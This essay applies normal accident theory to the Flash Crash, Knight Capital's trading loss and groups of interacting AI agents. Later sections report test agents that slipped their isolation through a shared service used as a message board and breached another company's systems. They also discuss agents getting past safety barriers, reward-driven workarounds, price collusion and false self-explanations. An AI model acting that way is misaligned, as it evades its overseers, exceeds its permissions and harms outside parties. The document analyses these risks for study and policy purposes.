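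On 6 May 2010, US markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour and regained most of it the same afternoon. Two years later, a firm lost more than $460 million after one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders.

### The Flash Crash

Investors were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. A mutual fund company in Kansas City wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall, so it set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so someone who sells E-minis gains if the market falls.

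Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures in the United States, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The fund's selling program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this used up the order.

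Such a rule can stop a large order from swamping a quiet market, but trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. Fast traders bought some of the fund's contracts without meaning to keep them. Limn's *Cool Trading* describes how algorithms repeatedly sold contracts to one another at high speed, like a "hot potato". If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has arrived.

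Other traders bought the falling E-minis and sold shares in the companies in the index, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

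Many individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange's systems were sending out public price data late, by more than 20 seconds on average for some shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading because these data didn't match faster feeds. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

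### How much did the sell order matter?

When the joint report came out, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit", though the report treated the fund's order as the trigger. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They looked particularly closely at 16 very active accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much at once. These high-frequency traders accounted for about 34 per cent of trading volume on the earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

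The 16 accounts did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, which counts against the idea that the fast programs suddenly went wrong. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

However, ordinary behaviour can do harm in unusual conditions. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further. At the start of the day, there had been buy orders for roughly 100,000 contracts, so a sale of that size would hardly have mattered. By 2:45, 2,000 contracts was more than all the remaining buy orders combined.

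The study's four authors had all worked for the CFTC, and the joint report relied partly on an early version of their analysis, so the study is not a fully independent check on the regulators either.

The size of the fund's order alone cannot explain the crash. The program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, when buyers had returned and prices were recovering.

*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes another disagreement between Aldrich and colleagues and the regulators. In their joint report, the regulators said that the pauses caused by conflicting price data had not played a dominant role, but Aldrich and colleagues considered the data problem a critical part of the event. The two explanations may partly concern different markets. The sell order and the shortage of buyers explain the fall in E-minis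 fairly well, while the late data could help explain why some shares kept falling after E-minis had begun to recover.

### One server out of eight

Knight Capital, a US firm that handled about a tenth of trading in the country's listed shares, had a much more ordinary problem. In July 2012 it was installing new code in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, but it used the same software switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

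The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg. That function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 the firm had moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg, so the function now kept sending orders.

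At Knight Capital, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The firm unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. A competitor soon took it over.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". But the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff could see the unwanted shares building up in one account, but the account also held shares from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from. The account had a limit of $2 million, but reaching it did not stop the router from sending orders.

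According to the SEC (2013), Knight Capital agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Which was a system accident?

Knight Capital's loss comes close to Perrow's original definition. The missing code, the reused switch and the misplaced counter were harmless separately, and nobody at the firm had anticipated what they would do together. But nobody had looked for the hazard, and an ordinary check of the eight servers could have exposed it. An automatic stop at $2 million could also have limited the loss, even if nobody understood the cause. The case therefore doesn't meet Perrow's later definition, in which everyone tries very hard to play safe.

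The Flash Crash is hard to classify because the market was complex and tightly coupled, but very little in it had failed. The fund's program followed its rule, the high-frequency traders behaved as they did every day, and the firms' safety checks worked as intended when they stopped trading. The only obvious breakdown was the delay in price data.

This makes the Flash Crash as awkward a case for Perrow's definition as the Mars Polar Lander. But he counts procedures as components, and a rule to sell $4.1 billion of contracts at any price was arguably a faulty procedure. If so, the Flash Crash is a better example of a system accident than the lander, and Min and Borch also find the properties of a normal accident in it.

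Part of the event was foreseeable, because any trader could have predicted that such a large order would push prices down on a day when traders were nervous. It was much harder to predict that some shares would sell for a penny, because that outcome depended on how thousands of other traders' private programs would respond.

### Programs that respond to one another's orders

Drawing on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's detailed studies of these responses, Min and Borch explain that trading algorithms monitor the order book, an exchange's electronic list of offers to buy and sell. If many buy orders for a share appear at once, an algorithm may predict that the price will rise and buy the share too. Its order then enters the book, where other algorithms can respond to it.

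These responses also connect markets in different places. A change in the price of index futures tends to change the prices of the underlying shares. Trading firms receive news of the change by microwave or optical fibre from the futures exchange's data centre near Chicago, and their computers at the stock exchanges' data centres in New Jersey respond within milliseconds. Most of these programs follow instructions that people wrote, but together they often behave in ways nobody can predict from the instructions.

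The public order book shows the size and price of E-mini orders near the current price, but not who placed them or why. A program therefore cannot use the book to distinguish a fund selling to protect its shares from one selling because it has learned something alarming about the economy. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, the program's designers have to rely on indirect signs, which may be wrong on an unusual day even if they are usually reliable.

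### What a careful firm does

Min and Borch asked whether firms could control these dangers with the methods of high reliability organisations. They and their colleagues carried out 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, mostly with people at trading firms, banks and hedge funds, but also with brokers, exchange officials and regulators. The firms generally tested new strategies on past market data and started them on a small scale. They also had a kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders.

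The researchers looked most closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system traded mainly in Chicago. They visited the firm three times, interviewed 18 people there and read internal documents, including incident reports.

In February 2017 a ship dragged its anchor across both of the transatlantic cables the firm relied on and cut them, a common-cause failure. The operator had laid the cables far apart so that one could replace the other. The trading system could keep running because it had a server beside the exchange's computers, but staff in London had lost their fast connection for monitoring it.

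Staff could still watch the orders with a slower tool. The head of trading decided this wasn't good enough and used the kill switch, although the firm was not losing money. The connection returned after about twelve hours. Staff then checked the system and all its orders, and later reviewed how they had handled the incident.

In 2018 Tyler Capital also hired a law firm to help simulate a disaster in which its trading strategies interacted badly and set off a market panic while its monitoring was faulty. Staff had to relax some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers then questioned them as a regulator might. They judged the existing protections extremely strong, but the firm still tightened some of its monitoring procedures.

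This looks much like the preoccupation with failure that Weick and Sutcliffe recommended, and a firm with these habits would probably have noticed 97 error messages. But the response to the cut cables took almost 30 minutes, and Knight Capital was ruined in 45. Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a critical failure, but they conclude that even well-organised firms may need extensive automatic safeguards to keep up with the programs.

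Tyler Capital is also a favourable case. It wanted to set a standard for its industry and agreed to be named, and the researchers believe it had gone further than most firms. Their study shows what careful practice looks like in a trading firm, but not how much that practice reduces losses.

### When every firm withdraws at once

A sailor who stops operations on an aircraft carrier usually makes the deck safer, but a trading firm that stops buying protects itself and leaves everybody else with one fewer buyer. During the Flash Crash, firms stopped trading because they could not trust their data or because prices were falling too fast. Each had a good reason, but together they removed the buyers who might have slowed the fall. MacKenzie described this as "individually prudent, rule-bound behavior" that could produce collective turmoil, if the data problem mattered as much as Aldrich and colleagues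 thought.

Stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level, create a similar problem. Suppose a share costs $100, and ten firms have orders at $99, $98 and so on down to $90. If each sale lowers the price by another dollar, a fall to $99 will set off all ten orders and take the price to $89. The firms cannot see the danger in advance because the orders stay hidden until the price triggers them.

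Making every firm more reliable therefore does not necessarily make the market more reliable. It might even worsen a crash if all the firms adopt the same safeguard with similar settings. *From latent risk to market collapse*, a paper that also draws on normal accident theory, recommends several layers of diverse defences.

One of Min and Borch's suggestions is to give market makers stronger duties. These firms offer to both buy and sell so that other traders have someone to trade with. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives, such as futures, to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam excused its market makers during extreme volatility, when other traders may need them most.

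A stricter duty to keep trading could bankrupt a market maker that had to buy throughout a crash. A firm would also need to be able to use its kill switch if it suspected its own program was faulty. Exchanges would have to allow for both cases while stopping firms from leaving merely because trading had become unprofitable.

### What circuit breakers can and cannot do

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. The CME's version does so when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price beyond a fixed range. For the E-mini in 2010, the range was six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it did at the start of each day.

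A five-second pause loosens the coupling between one sale and the next. Normally a sale lowers the price, which prompts another program to sell before buyers can respond. The pause interrupts this chain while new buy orders collect. Five seconds gives a person little time to investigate, but it is a long time for programs that can act in millionths of a second.

The E-mini recovered right after the pause, which suggests that the circuit breaker worked, although a single case cannot show what would have happened without it. The New York Stock Exchange had also paused some trading, but without the same benefit. Technical trouble there had sent many orders to its rival Nasdaq, whose systems struggled with the extra volume. Min and Borch point out that pauses meant to contain local trouble created new interactions, as Perrow would have expected.

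A circuit breaker in one market also doesn't stop connected markets from falling, as happened when shares collapsed after the E-mini recovered. It can't force anyone to return and buy. And because it reacts to prices, it may be slow to catch an error like Knight Capital's, in which a firm spread billions of dollars of unwanted trades across 154 companies. A firm needs an automatic limit on its own orders to catch that kind of error.

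US regulators strengthened circuit breakers after 2010, but sudden price swings continued. In October 2014 the prices of US government bonds rose sharply for about six minutes and fell back in the next six, for no apparent reason. Some researchers have counted about fourteen much smaller crashes per trading day, on average, in US markets. Most go largely unnoticed, so Perrow would probably call them incidents rather than accidents. They could still help researchers test his theory, because they are frequent enough to compare across markets with different trading rules.

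## Do these theories fit groups of interacting AI agents?

A trading algorithm does one job, usually by following rules that people wrote. Companies now also use AI agents built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce and respond to language. Such an agent can read a request, plan several steps, search files, run other programs and write to people or to other agents. Its developers don't write a rule for each step, so it can handle more varied work than a trading algorithm, but nobody can predict what it will do by reading a set of rules.

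*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains why an organisation might end up with a group of agents. Each department automates its own work, but the departments depend on one another. When a company hires somebody, for example, its personnel agent has to work with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that sets up pay.

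### How agents become linked

The most visible links between agents are the messages they send each other. In a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Three other agents then do their jobs properly with the number they received: one orders materials for 105,000 units, another books overtime at the factory, and a third reserves trucks and warehouses.

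A true message can also do harm if its recipient misunderstands it. In another invented case, an agent managing an electricity grid reports that a damaged substation is "stable", meaning it will not bring down its neighbours but cannot yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. They all switch on their appliances, and the substation fails again.

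Agents that never exchange messages can still affect each other through shared tools and data. If one agent enters a wrong address in a customer database, every agent that later reads the entry will use the wrong address. A shared service can also run out of capacity, as the remote centre did when San Francisco's driverless taxis stalled.

Agents built on the same model can make the same mistakes even if they share nothing else. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one model. Criminals find wording that this model misjudges, so all five agents approve the criminals' payments, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Such arrangements are likely to be common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that leading models cost so much to train that few companies can make them. Even models from different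 companies learn from much of the same text.

Suppose each of the five agents misjudges one payment in ten, and the system follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a weakness in the model that misleads all five at once. The majority will then be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below that. When the majority is wrong, all five agents will nearly always agree, so a person looking for disagreement will get no warning.

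### From "normal AI accidents" to groups of agents

Researchers applied Perrow's theory to AI before interacting AI agents were in use. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued that many uses of AI could be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Engineers often cannot explain why a trained system produced a result, and they cannot test it in every situation it will face. Many AI systems also act too fast for a person to stop them, especially in markets, on computer networks and in battle. Automatic monitors and shut-offs add parts that can fail and may lead people to trust the system too much.

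Maas added that people may not know what a near miss would look like in an opaque AI system, and would then lose the chance to learn from it. Perrow's plants had this problem to a lesser degree, because staff could recognise a near miss when a relief valve stuck and the plant survived.

He also described settings where the danger is smaller. An algorithm that advises courts on sentences may be biased, but courts act slowly enough for somebody to check its advice for errors. In health care and transport, all the organisations involved want safe systems and have a reason to share what they learn. Neither protection works well between military or commercial rivals, who gain from speed and secrecy.

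Maas argues from AI's resemblance to older technologies, not from a count of AI accidents. He also uses terms more loosely than Perrow. He lists the Challenger disaster among the failures the theory has helped explain, although Perrow excluded it. He uses "common-mode failure" for cases in which nobody can tell where an error began, rather than for failures with a common cause.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) combined Perrow's theory with research on high reliability organisations. They claimed that any large enough system will produce normal accidents, which Perrow never claimed of linear systems.

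Their most useful example comes from the control equipment of the 1970s and 1980s. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as it learns how a machine responds. While the machine runs steadily, the controller has little to learn from, and its settings slowly drift. After a long calm, the machine suddenly begins to swing back and forth. The swings give the controller new information, so it corrects its settings and the machine steadies. Engineers call this "bursting". No part has broken, and testing the controller alone would not reveal the problem, because it occurs only when the controller is running a real machine.

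By 2025 attention had moved from single AI systems to groups. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group can fail: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They also give reasons to expect AI to change the networks it joins. Networks may grow larger because people can copy software cheaply. There will be less time between steps because agents work fast. An agent may also have more connections than the person or program it replaces, because it can do many kinds of work. In Perrow's terms, larger networks and extra connections add interactions, and greater speed tightens the coupling.

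*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, uses two hypothetical scenarios to examine harm to a large part of society. The first assumes that AI agents run an electricity system at every level, from washing machines to trade between countries. A favourable weather forecast leads some trading agents to buy electricity. The price rises slightly, so agents that follow trends buy too, and trade publications report the rise, which attracts more buyers. The price stops reflecting the cost of generating power until some shock brings it down. Darius and his colleagues accept that real trading agents may have rules for selling in time, but argue that even brief imitation could do damage.

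In the second scenario, agents handle welfare claims for public authorities and for citizens, and pass their assessments of people to one another. An early mistake about one claimant spreads among them. Eventually the agents rank citizens by reputation, although nobody designed a ranking and no official can say where a low score came from.

Scenarios like these can show how a failure might unfold, but not how likely it is. Reid and colleagues summarize the common ground as "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". This is true of any system whose parts interact, so it is useful for a particular group of agents only once somebody finds out how far errors spread within it.

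### What the experiments measured

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment with 100 news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. The older GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as with jokes or for teenagers, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. It answered about 96 per cent correctly at first and under 60 per cent after the eighth rewrite. Losing only 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers at each rewrite would be enough to produce this fall.

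Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably keep more of the facts. Some of the loss also came from the instructions, since a humorous article for teenagers can reasonably leave out a date, which is different from getting it wrong.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, planning in a game and repairing software. Each arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so differences in results were more likely to come from the arrangement.

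The largest gain from using a group instead of a single agent was 81 per cent, in financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate pieces. In planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

The study also measured how much errors grew in the records of the agents' work. They grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and a program combined their results, but by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent checked the results first. These figures do not mean that one group gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The higher figure reflects mistakes that nobody caught, which is a familiar problem in organisations of any kind. It is not evidence of an accident of interaction, because those agents never communicated.

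Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single error from agent to agent. They planted one false statement in a group and counted how many agents came to repeat it or depend on it, leaving out agents that mentioned it only to reject it. They then fitted the results to a model much like those used for epidemics. In each round, an agent that relies on the falsehood has a chance β of passing it to any agent that receives its messages. An agent that has picked it up drops it again with chance δ. If an agent hears from m others that rely on the falsehood, its chance of adopting it in the next round is:

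P = 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

In the decentralised groups, where agents exchanged messages directly, β was 0.37, so one such source persuades an agent 37 per cent of the time and three do so 75 per cent of the time. If every agent hears from k others, a rare falsehood will at first become more common whenever βk is greater than δ. With three sources, βk is 1.11, while δ in these groups was 0.025.

The other arrangements differed in how readily agents passed the falsehood on, but it spread widely in all of them:

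| Arrangement | Passed on (β) | Dropped (δ) | Agents relying on it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with links inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The low values of δ matter most here because they mean that an agent almost never gave up the falsehood once it had adopted it. One explanation, from Reid and colleagues, is that language models tend to agree with what they are told, so each agent that accepts a claim adds to the pressure on the rest. A group whose agents looked up facts independently should have a higher δ, so the percentages in the table do not apply to every group.

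Xie and colleagues found that a central agent carried the error to everyone, while Kim and colleagues found that central coordination limited errors. They measured different things, but both results make sense because a central agent can either check what it receives or just forward it. An experiment in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash formed their own network, in which some became much better connected than others. False claims from central agents spread faster and further than those from agents at the edge, which often did not spread. But when the more reliable agents were in the centre, accurate information spread through the group and other agents corrected their answers.

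*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared fixed networks under hostile conditions. Errors spread least when agents formed a ring and most when a few hubs had many connections. The study's amplification factor in the hub network was 1.45, and a countermeasure reduced it to 1.12. An engineer therefore needs to know how many connections the network has, which agents are the hubs, and how good those agents are.

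None of these experiments produced a normal accident in Perrow's original sense. In the study by Xie and colleagues, one error travelled along message paths that the designers had laid out. Perrow would call this a component failure accident, no matter how far the error spread. Of the cases so far, the misunderstanding about the "stable" substation comes closest to his idea, because two agents did their work as intended and nobody had compared their vocabularies. But that case is invented, and the design was the only component that failed.

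### Agents that were meant to be isolated

The most serious real case so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents meant to be isolated had begun using a shared software service as a message board. A security alert on 27 June led staff to this activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later said that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response.

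The shared service was a hidden connection of the kind Perrow described, because it was there for another purpose. But it was no longer hidden by July. According to Axios, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board a month before the alert. OpenAI may not have foreseen how far the agents would go, but some of its staff knew that the isolation had failed. We would also need to know how many harmless alerts they handled in the same weeks to judge their decision fairly.

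### Where Perrow's theory fits

Many groups of AI agents fit Perrow's list of what makes a system complex well. One component, such as a model or a database, serves many others. Agents can affect one another in several ways, including some that no diagram shows. People only partly understand how the model reaches its results, and much of their information about faults is indirect.

Unlike reactors, agents can describe their own work in ordinary language, but Williams and Yampolskiy warn that their explanations may be plausible but wrong. They cite experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, in which the left hemisphere confidently made up reasons for actions that the right one had started. An agent's false explanation could mislead people as badly as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

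Even a group of agents that works in seconds may be loosely coupled if its output is a draft that somebody will read the next day. In the example, misreading the chart would have done little harm if the manufacturer's agents had only been advising a purchasing manager. The group became tightly coupled because the second agent could spend money as soon as the first had finished. Leveson's objection to Perrow's chart applies here too. Coupling depends on the particular design and on what people allow the agents to do, so nobody can place AI agents as a whole in one corner of Perrow's chart.

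Software can also have more slack than a chemical plant. Staff can often restart a group of agents, return to an earlier version or restore a database. But they cannot take back a payment that a supplier has spent, or a private message that strangers have read. A group may therefore be tightly or loosely coupled depending more on where the first irreversible step comes than on how fast the agents act.

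### Agents with goals

In Perrow's accidents, failures combine by chance. The human operators have goals, but they are usually trying to end the trouble. Unlike a stuck valve, an AI agent that meets an obstacle may try another way to complete its task, even if the obstacle is a safety barrier. Axios reports that OpenAI traced the agents' actions in July to attempts to complete the tests it had set them, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a problem by unintended means.

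A safety calculation based on random faults can be far too optimistic when an agent keeps trying to get past a system's barriers. Suppose a system has three independent barriers, and each fails to stop a random fault once in 100 times. A fault will get past all three once in a million times. But if an agent can make 100 separate attempts at each barrier, with the same 1 per cent chance every time, it will get past any one barrier about 63 per cent of the time and past all three about 25 per cent of the time. This example is simplified, since real attempts are not independent of one another and most agents have no reason to try.

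Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, concludes from such differences that social scientists should stop treating AI agents only as tools. He argues that agents learn from one another, adapt and coordinate in ways nobody programmed, and that researchers should study the resulting behaviour as they study behaviour in human groups. He separates conduct that merely departs from accepted norms from conduct that breaks a regulation or a criminal law. Two agents that together distort prices in an online market without breaking any law would belong in the first category.

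Campedelli asks whether theories of human crime will work for machines, and leaves the question open. His approach does cover harm that occurs without any failure, which Perrow's theory of accidents leaves out. For example, if the pricing agents of competing firms learn to keep prices high, customers lose money even though each agent may be doing exactly what its owner wanted.

Groups of agents are also harder to score in advance because they adapt. An engineer can score a refinery's complexity before it opens and expect most of its pipes to stay where they are. The agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash built their network while they worked, and the agents in OpenAI's test acquired a connection that nobody had planned. A score based on the original design would not have matched the running system. As with Snook's practical drift, somebody has to keep checking what the parts are actually doing.

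Perrow's theory is about different failures combining, so it fits poorly when copies of one model all make the same mistake. If a thousand copies misread the same sentence, a single failure has happened a thousand times. Rausand and Lundteigen's work on common causes describes this better. The remedy is also different, because separating the agents would not prevent errors that never depended on contact between them.

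### Accidents that researchers can repeat

Researchers can't rerun the Three Mile Island accident with a different valve, but they can run a group of AI agents thousands of times, change one connection and record every message. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000 runs, which may be expensive.

This would let researchers avoid the circular reasoning that troubled Perrow, because they could score many arrangements before any had an accident. The study by Kim and colleagues shows that such comparisons are possible, although it was not designed to test Perrow's theory. Its statistical model accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so performance also depended heavily on factors the researchers had not captured.

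Repeated testing has limits. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same group may behave differently the next time. Reid and colleagues warn that a new version of one model can change how the whole group behaves, which makes earlier tests out of date. A test also leaves out most of the people, companies and other agents that the group will meet in use. Thirty thousand runs without a failure, all with the same customers and suppliers, provide little evidence about how the group will interact with somebody who was not in the test.

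A hazard can go unnoticed even when the records are complete, as happened with Knight Capital's unread e-mails. A group of agents can produce far more text than its owners could read. If the log contains a message that reveals the hazard, the hazard was knowable, but it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to have found that message in time.

### Who is responsible, and who will insure?

Beck's organised irresponsibility seems to fit cases where agents belonging to several companies together cause a loss. Williams and Yampolskiy list the owner, operator, manufacturer and designer as possible culprits even when only one AI system is involved. They discuss the legal scholar Lior, who imagines a security robot injuring a child in a shopping centre. Lior would hold liable whoever exposed the victim to a much greater risk than the victim created in return. This test is close to Luhmann's distinction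 between risk and danger. Lior also suggests mapping everyone involved as a network and looking for the parties with the most important connections.

That works well for the robot, whose owner is easy to find. It is harder to apply when each of six companies contributed an ordinary message and none of them took an unusual risk. Maas points out that a company may also avoid the question by keeping an employee in charge of a system that moves too fast for anyone to supervise, who then takes the blame when it fails.

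But responsibility is sometimes clearer. Reid and colleagues discuss groups in which one organisation chooses and controls all the agents, so that organisation can hardly claim that the harm came from elsewhere. In the July incident, OpenAI ran the test, received the alert and decided to continue. Beck's description fits the imagined welfare agents much better, because their ranking of citizens would be a by-product of many offices' normal work, and a claimant would have no decision to appeal against.

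Maas expected normal AI accidents to cause trouble for insurance as well as liability. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time, so the requests show that insurers were worried, but not that they had stopped covering AI losses.

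Beck might have taken these requests as proof that nobody can calculate the danger, and he would have been partly right, because insurers have few past claims to work from and the technology changes before they can collect more. An executive at the insurance broker Aon gave the newspaper another reason. He said insurers could bear a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake. This is the floodplain problem again, and it would remain even if insurers knew the odds of a serious fault in a widely used model.

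## What can be done about a risk that cannot be assessed in advance?

Insurers can decline a risk they cannot price, but governments still have to decide whether to allow the technology behind it. Perrow's theory suggests ways to make accidents rarer or less harmful without predicting any particular one. Designers can loosen the coupling between parts, which gives people more time to act, or reduce complexity, which leaves fewer interactions to discover. People can also accept that accidents will happen and limit the damage.

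### Abandon, restrict or improve

In the last chapter of *Normal accidents*, Perrow sorts technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and how much the alternatives would cost. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because he thinks their risks outweigh any reasonable benefit. He would restrict marine transport, which the world can hardly do without, and genetic engineering, which promises large benefits. He would tolerate chemical plants, aircraft and air traffic control, because they are already self-correcting to some degree and could be improved further with modest effort.

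Perrow would close nuclear plants but keep chemical plants, although both are complex and tightly coupled. A technology's place on his chart therefore does not determine what he would do with it.

The harm done by abandoning a technology depends on what replaces it. In *Electricity generation and health*, Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, while nuclear power caused fewer than one. Replacing reactors with coal will therefore probably kill more people in an average year than keeping them running. Perrow could reply that an average is a poor measure of the rare accident that ruins a whole region, which is what he wants to prevent.

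Perrow's method also assumes that people can estimate the worst accident before it happens. His 1984 book placed chemical plants among the technologies to tolerate. In December of that year, a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands.

### Smaller targets

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow relies less on the difference between system accidents and other disasters. He argues that organisations will sometimes fail to prevent a disaster and then fail to respond well, whether it begins with a storm, a faulty valve or a terrorist. He therefore wants to break up concentrations of people in dangerous places, of hazardous material, and of economic power in a few companies, because these concentrations make such failures catastrophic. If most of a country's computers run one company's software, a single flaw can expose them all, and the company may be rich enough to resist regulation.

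Suppose a company keeps 90 tonnes of chlorine at one site, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing it all. If it divides the chlorine equally among nine distant sites, each with the same chance of losing its share, it will still lose 0.09 tonnes a year on average. Leaks will happen about nine times as often, but each will release only 10 tonnes. Dividing the chlorine is worthwhile if people can escape a small cloud but not a large one. However, the company will have to make more deliveries, inspect more sites and give up economies of scale. The benefit also shrinks if all nine sites share a faulty valve design.

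Replacing the hazardous material avoids this trade-off. After the attacks of September 2001, the Blue Plains sewage treatment plant in Washington, D.C., switched from chlorine gas to liquid bleach, so a ruptured tank could no longer send a cloud of chlorine over the city.

### Precaution or resilience?

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act before they have proof of harm. Governments agreed in the Rio Declaration of 1992 that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

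CFCs show the difference between the two versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio version could have justified restricting these coolants once chemists suspected them of destroying ozone, but not before. The stronger version might have kept them off the market from the start, if regulators had demanded proof that the chemicals were harmless everywhere. That would have avoided a danger nobody yet knew about, but it would also have kept in use the poisonous coolants that CFCs replaced, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide.

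The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that the same technology often brings both danger and safety, so banning it to prevent an unknown harm can cause deaths. Precaution also uses up money on hazards that never materialise. He preferred to spend more of that money on resilience, the capacity to recover from whatever happens, which includes spare resources, general knowledge and skilled people.

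Suppose a city faces 100 equally likely hazards, exactly one of which will strike and do $1 billion of damage. It has $100 million to spend, and preventing one hazard costs $10 million. If it prevents ten, it has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing the one that would strike, and its expected loss is $900 million. If it instead spends the money on emergency crews who can halve the damage from any hazard, its expected loss is $500 million. The crews may also help with a hazard that is not on the list.

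Better knowledge can reverse the result. If the city learns that two of the hazards account for 95 per cent of the danger, it can prevent both for $20 million and cut its expected loss to $50 million. Wildavsky accepted this and recommended prevention when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

His argument is weakest for irreversible harm, such as the extinction of a species. Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger also raises a problem for learning by trial and error, because the people who learn from an accident may not be the ones it harms.

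Resilience mainly limits damage, although spare supplies and staff also loosen coupling. Precaution can prevent a dangerous connection, but only if somebody suspects it or regulators are willing to give up many harmless technologies too.

### Plans that reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke doubts that organisations are as ready to recover as they claim. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he calls some disaster plans "fantasy documents" because they reassure people about dangers that nobody knows how to control. The US Postal Service, for example, planned to give change-of-address cards to the survivors of a nuclear war.

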